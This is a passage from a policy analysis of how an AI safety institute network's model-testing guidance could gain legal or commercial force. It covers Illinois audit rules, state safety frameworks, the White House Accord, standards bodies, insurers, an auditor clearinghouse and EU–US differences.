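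The rules on independence are fairly strict. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can also see the full text of redacted documents that the company has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public will learn less, because the company only has to publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

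The law is much vaguer about how the auditor should judge a company's tests. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, auditing standards cover things like planning the work, collecting evidence and staying independent, but not how to test whether a language model can break into a computer network. An auditor could reasonably look to the network's guidance for "best practices", but could also choose the American draft, RAND's suggestions or their own method.

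The auditor may not need an evaluation standard. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing each new model on 50 hacking problems, with one attempt at each. If it does so, the auditor can report that it complied. An auditor who knew the network's guidance would notice that so few problems give an imprecise score. The auditor could advise the company to use more, since the audit report must include recommendations, but the company would still have passed.

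Illinois also needs qualified auditors. Its law requires them to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of advanced AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column first published in the *Chicago Tribune*, argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. That is a fair description of 2026, but the first audits are more than a year away. The institutes have some of the few public employees who have tested advanced models. If the institutes helped train auditors before 2028, those auditors would probably use the common methods.

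### Promises in published frameworks

Like Illinois, California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, but they do not require audits. California's SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The network's guidance could fall under any of these categories, although it is not a formal standard.

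The guidance would gain legal force indirectly if a developer wrote it into the framework that California requires. The state lets developers choose much of what goes into their frameworks, but its attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow them. For example, the network advises keeping a fifth of each benchmark for the final test. A company that promised to do this could be penalized for using those questions to refine its prompts, while one that never mentioned the guidance would not risk this penalty by ignoring it.

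The most specific promises carry the most legal risk, so developers may write only that they "consider" the network's guidance. They can also change a promise, as long as they publish the new framework and their reasons within 30 days. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under these laws, so outsiders would have to persuade a state official to enforce them.

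DLA Piper sees the three laws as an emerging national standard for transparency. A company has little reason to write a separate framework for each state, so if customers or the AI Office persuaded it to adopt the network's methods in a single framework, officials in all three states could hold the company to those methods.

### The White House Accord

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text calls for controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of them.

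The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

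The Accord does not give these auditors an evaluation standard either. The companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards themselves. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai objects that the text also does not define who may audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might let a university group attack its newest model for two months, while the other might ask the consultants who designed its controls to confirm that the controls exist. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the text does leave these points undefined.

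NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guidance on testing, would be an obvious choice for the companies. The network's text builds on it, so auditors who used it would follow many of the steps in that text. January is probably the best time for the American center to propose this, because once six companies have written their own minimum standards and paid for systems to meet them, they will have a reason to defend those standards.

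A company that breaks the Accord faces no specific penalty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The government's early reviews of models with strong hacking abilities are also voluntary, and officials cannot block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). However, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might treat a developer's false claim to have tested a model by a particular method as deceptive. The Commission's chairman helps to lead the White House task force on AI, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The Accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

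### Three ways to work with standards bodies

Standards organisations offer a slower route that could reach more countries. Their standards are usually voluntary, but lawmakers can make them binding by citing them. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compares three ways for the institutes to take part:

| | Allied countries | United States and China | Global standards bodies |
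|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | institutes from the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul statement | American and Chinese institutes, perhaps with the other signatories | national standards bodies, with institutes as advisers |
| Ability to respond to change | high | medium | low |
| Legitimacy | low | medium | high |
| Technical expertise | high | high | low |
| Suitable subject | safety thresholds | plans for responding to incidents | shared methods for interpreting how models work |

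The institute network is close to Fort's model of allied countries, and its first guidance confirms that a small group can work quickly. Fort expected like-minded governments to agree on common thresholds comparatively easily, but they still have none more than two years after promising them in Seoul.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries with the most advanced developers. Fort suggested starting with subjects that build trust, such as what a company should do after an incident. That would avoid exchanging the most sensitive tests. Fort warned that an agreement would need strong political support and that American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies was the main obstacle. The American center would need a new mandate to negotiate common standards with a Chinese institute, because it has a stated aim of countering authoritarian influence.

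The main global forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members, had published 31 standards and was preparing another 35. Each country has one seat, usually held by its national standards body, so an institute would have to advise that body or get one of its own experts nominated to a working group. Working through the committee would bring in countries such as Brazil and India. The committee also needs the institutes' expertise, because its members are mostly generalists who consult companies at home and may end up representing those companies' interests.

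Fort's three models can be combined. For example, the institutes could agree on a method among themselves and then submit it to SC 42, which would save the committee some of the early drafting. To do this regularly, the British institute would probably need a broader mandate and more staff. The American institute's name includes "standards", which suggests that this work already falls within its role.

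The greatest difficulty is that ISO normally revises its standards only every five years, although a committee can start sooner. At the rate METR estimated in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would double more than 16 times in that period. ISO also charges for most of its standards, so a small company or a university group might have to pay to read a text the institutes had written with public money.

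European standards for AI have also been slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards to support the AI Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Those rules cover systems such as software that screens job applicants and are separate from the rules for general-purpose models, but the delay suggests that the AI Office should not wait for a formal standard before it tells developers how to test.

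A European standard would have one legal advantage over the Code. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and officially listed, is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers, while a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way. The institutes' methods for recording and repeating tests could suit such a standard, since they will probably change more slowly than the tests themselves.

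### Customers and insurers

A large customer can give voluntary guidance commercial force by refusing to buy from companies that don't follow it. Governments already set conditions for the AI they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, as Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reports. A similar order could require bidders to supply a test report that follows the network's guidance. Contracting officers would then reject bids from developers that ignored it.

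Many American companies also will not buy software without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how well the seller protects its customers' data. According to Desai, the American accountants' professional body (AICPA) has joined with the company AIUC to combine SOC 2 with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Both organisations could adopt the institutes' methods without waiting for a law, though they currently use AIUC's own standard.

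AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) insures AI agents, among its other business. An insurer can reward good testing with lower prices. If it thinks an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim, it has to charge at least $200,000. If reliable tests convince it that the chance is 1%, it can charge $100,000. Developers that refused to run the tests would pay the higher price or might not find cover.

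Customers and insurers have less reason to care about the dangerous capabilities that most worry governments. A bank will test whether an agent leaks its clients' data, but it gains little from learning whether the same model could help a stranger make a virus. An insurer limits each policy to a fixed sum, so it may pay the same for an attack that kills 100 people as for one that kills 100,000. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to spread the institutes' methods for testing agents and reporting results than their work on weapons.

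### A clearinghouse for auditors

Accreditation would apply to the auditors themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that developers now either test their own models or choose the companies that test them. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

The federation proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that joined would pay a fee into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would choose each developer's auditor, so the auditor would have less to gain from pleasing the developer. The federation compares this with outside crash tests for cars and the accredited firms that audit public companies. It also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of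 federal agencies, which makes publicly supervised private auditors more important.

The clearinghouse could give the institutes' methods more force than any other measure proposed in the United States if it required auditors to know and use them. It would choose which auditors applied the guidance and could withdraw accreditation from those who applied it badly. Illinois could then accept the clearinghouse's accreditation as proof of competence, which would help ease the shortage of recognised auditors.

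The clearinghouse is still only a proposal, and its weakness is that developers could decline to join. Those with the best safeguards would probably join first, because they have the least to fear from an auditor they did not choose. Congress or large customers would need to make joining hard to avoid. Customers could, for example, buy only from developers that had joined.

### The Manchester Compact

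Governments could also jointly endorse the institutes' work. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human control of AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI.

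The plan for independent checks gives the network an opportunity to promote its guidance, because governments that promise to have models checked will need some agreement on how to do it. Britain, which coordinates both the network and the G20 talks, could propose the existing guidance as a starting point. China and India belong to the G20 but not to the network, so they had no part in writing the guidance and might ask for changes before endorsing it.

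There is a precedent for this in banking. G20 leaders endorsed the Basel Committee's stricter capital rules at a summit in Seoul in November 2010, without needing to understand every formula, and member countries then wrote most of the rules into national law. But the committee had already agreed on numbers, while the network has no capability thresholds to offer. If the Compact repeats the Seoul AI summit's promise of common thresholds without setting a date or naming who must write them, it may also fail to produce any.

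Nobody would penalize a developer for ignoring the Compact. To give it force, each government would have to change its own laws, contracts or testing programmes. Britain could, for example, give its institute the legal power it still lacks to demand access to a model.

### Would developers stop cooperating?

Attaching penalties to the institutes' advice could make the companies they test trust them less. The UK AI Security Institute describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, and its feedback can help them strengthen their safeguards against specific attacks. A company may accept that help less readily if the institute's findings could later lead to a fine. The British institute is especially vulnerable to a loss of trust because a developer can stop giving it models.

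The risk is much smaller if the institutes share their methods but not their confidential results. The AI Office can demand a model and test it using the common method without seeing any of the British institute's findings. An auditor in Illinois can do the same with documents from the developer. A company that shut out the British testers would not lower its chance of a penalty in either case, and it would lose their advice.

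Some developers also have reason to support common rules, because they would rather run one accepted test than slightly different ones for the EU, three states and several large customers. The French data protection authority settled nearly all complaints by letter, which shows that penalties and informal cooperation can exist together. That example is only partly reassuring, because companies could not opt out of French law.

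The objection is strongest where a government wants to use an institute's findings as evidence. If Germany links its new institute directly to the AI Office, companies may be careful about what they volunteer to the institute. Germany could accept that caution more easily than Britain could, because the Office can require access to the model anyway.

### Fixing a weak method in law

A second risk is that lawmakers and auditors make an early, undemanding text the permanent standard. The network's guidance sets no minimum effort for elicitation, so if following it were enough to pass an audit, a company could pass by trying a few prompts and recording them carefully. Its lawyers might advise against trying more, because a better prompt could reveal a capability that required expensive safeguards.

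Laws can avoid some of this by the way they refer to outside texts. A law that requires "the July 2026 guidance" fixes that version until lawmakers amend the law. A law that requires the latest version changes with each revision the network makes, but this lets unelected officials keep changing companies' duties. Critics made a similar complaint about the Working Party's guidelines.

The EU's approach seems better than either. The Code requires at least the state of the art, so the network's guidance could show what any competent evaluator should do, and the AI Office could still ask for more when better methods existed. The drawback is that developers cannot be sure that following a published text will protect them. An expiry date on the guidance would help American states, whose laws are less flexible. If auditors could rely on each version for only a year, the network would have to renew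 it regularly or auditors could no longer use it.

Waiting for better science also has a drawback, because the companies that signed the Accord will write their own minimum standards by the end of January whether or not the institutes have a perfect text. A modest public method that requires testers to keep records and report margins of error is better than a private one that outsiders cannot examine.

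### One text in Washington and Brussels

American and European authorities could adopt the same guidance, apply it accurately, and still reach different conclusions, because their laws require them to answer different questions. Suppose a company tries 20 prompts on a model, finds that the model's score is still rising, and stops because its budget has run out. It follows the guidance by recording all this. An American auditor who is checking whether the company followed its own framework may find nothing wrong. The AI Office may decide that the company failed to measure what a determined criminal could achieve.

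The data protection authorities had a similar problem with Google. The six cases ended differently, but the authorities' common findings still saved work. The company in the example could give both authorities the same logs, and neither would need to repeat the first 20 prompts, though the AI Office could ask for more.

The institutes could narrow the differences by publishing worked examples, as the Working Party did in 2007 for personal data. They could take several anonymised test reports, say whether each shows what the tester claims, and explain why. The American center and the AI Office would then discover disagreements while discussing the examples, before a company's money was at stake.

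Europe's privacy authorities had a court that could eventually settle what "personal data" meant for all of them, but no court has authority over both the AI Office and an American state. The White House also has little reason to accept a European reading of a text that its own center helped write. Where European and American authorities disagree about how much testing is enough, companies that sell in both markets will probably have to meet the stricter requirement or keep some models out of Europe.
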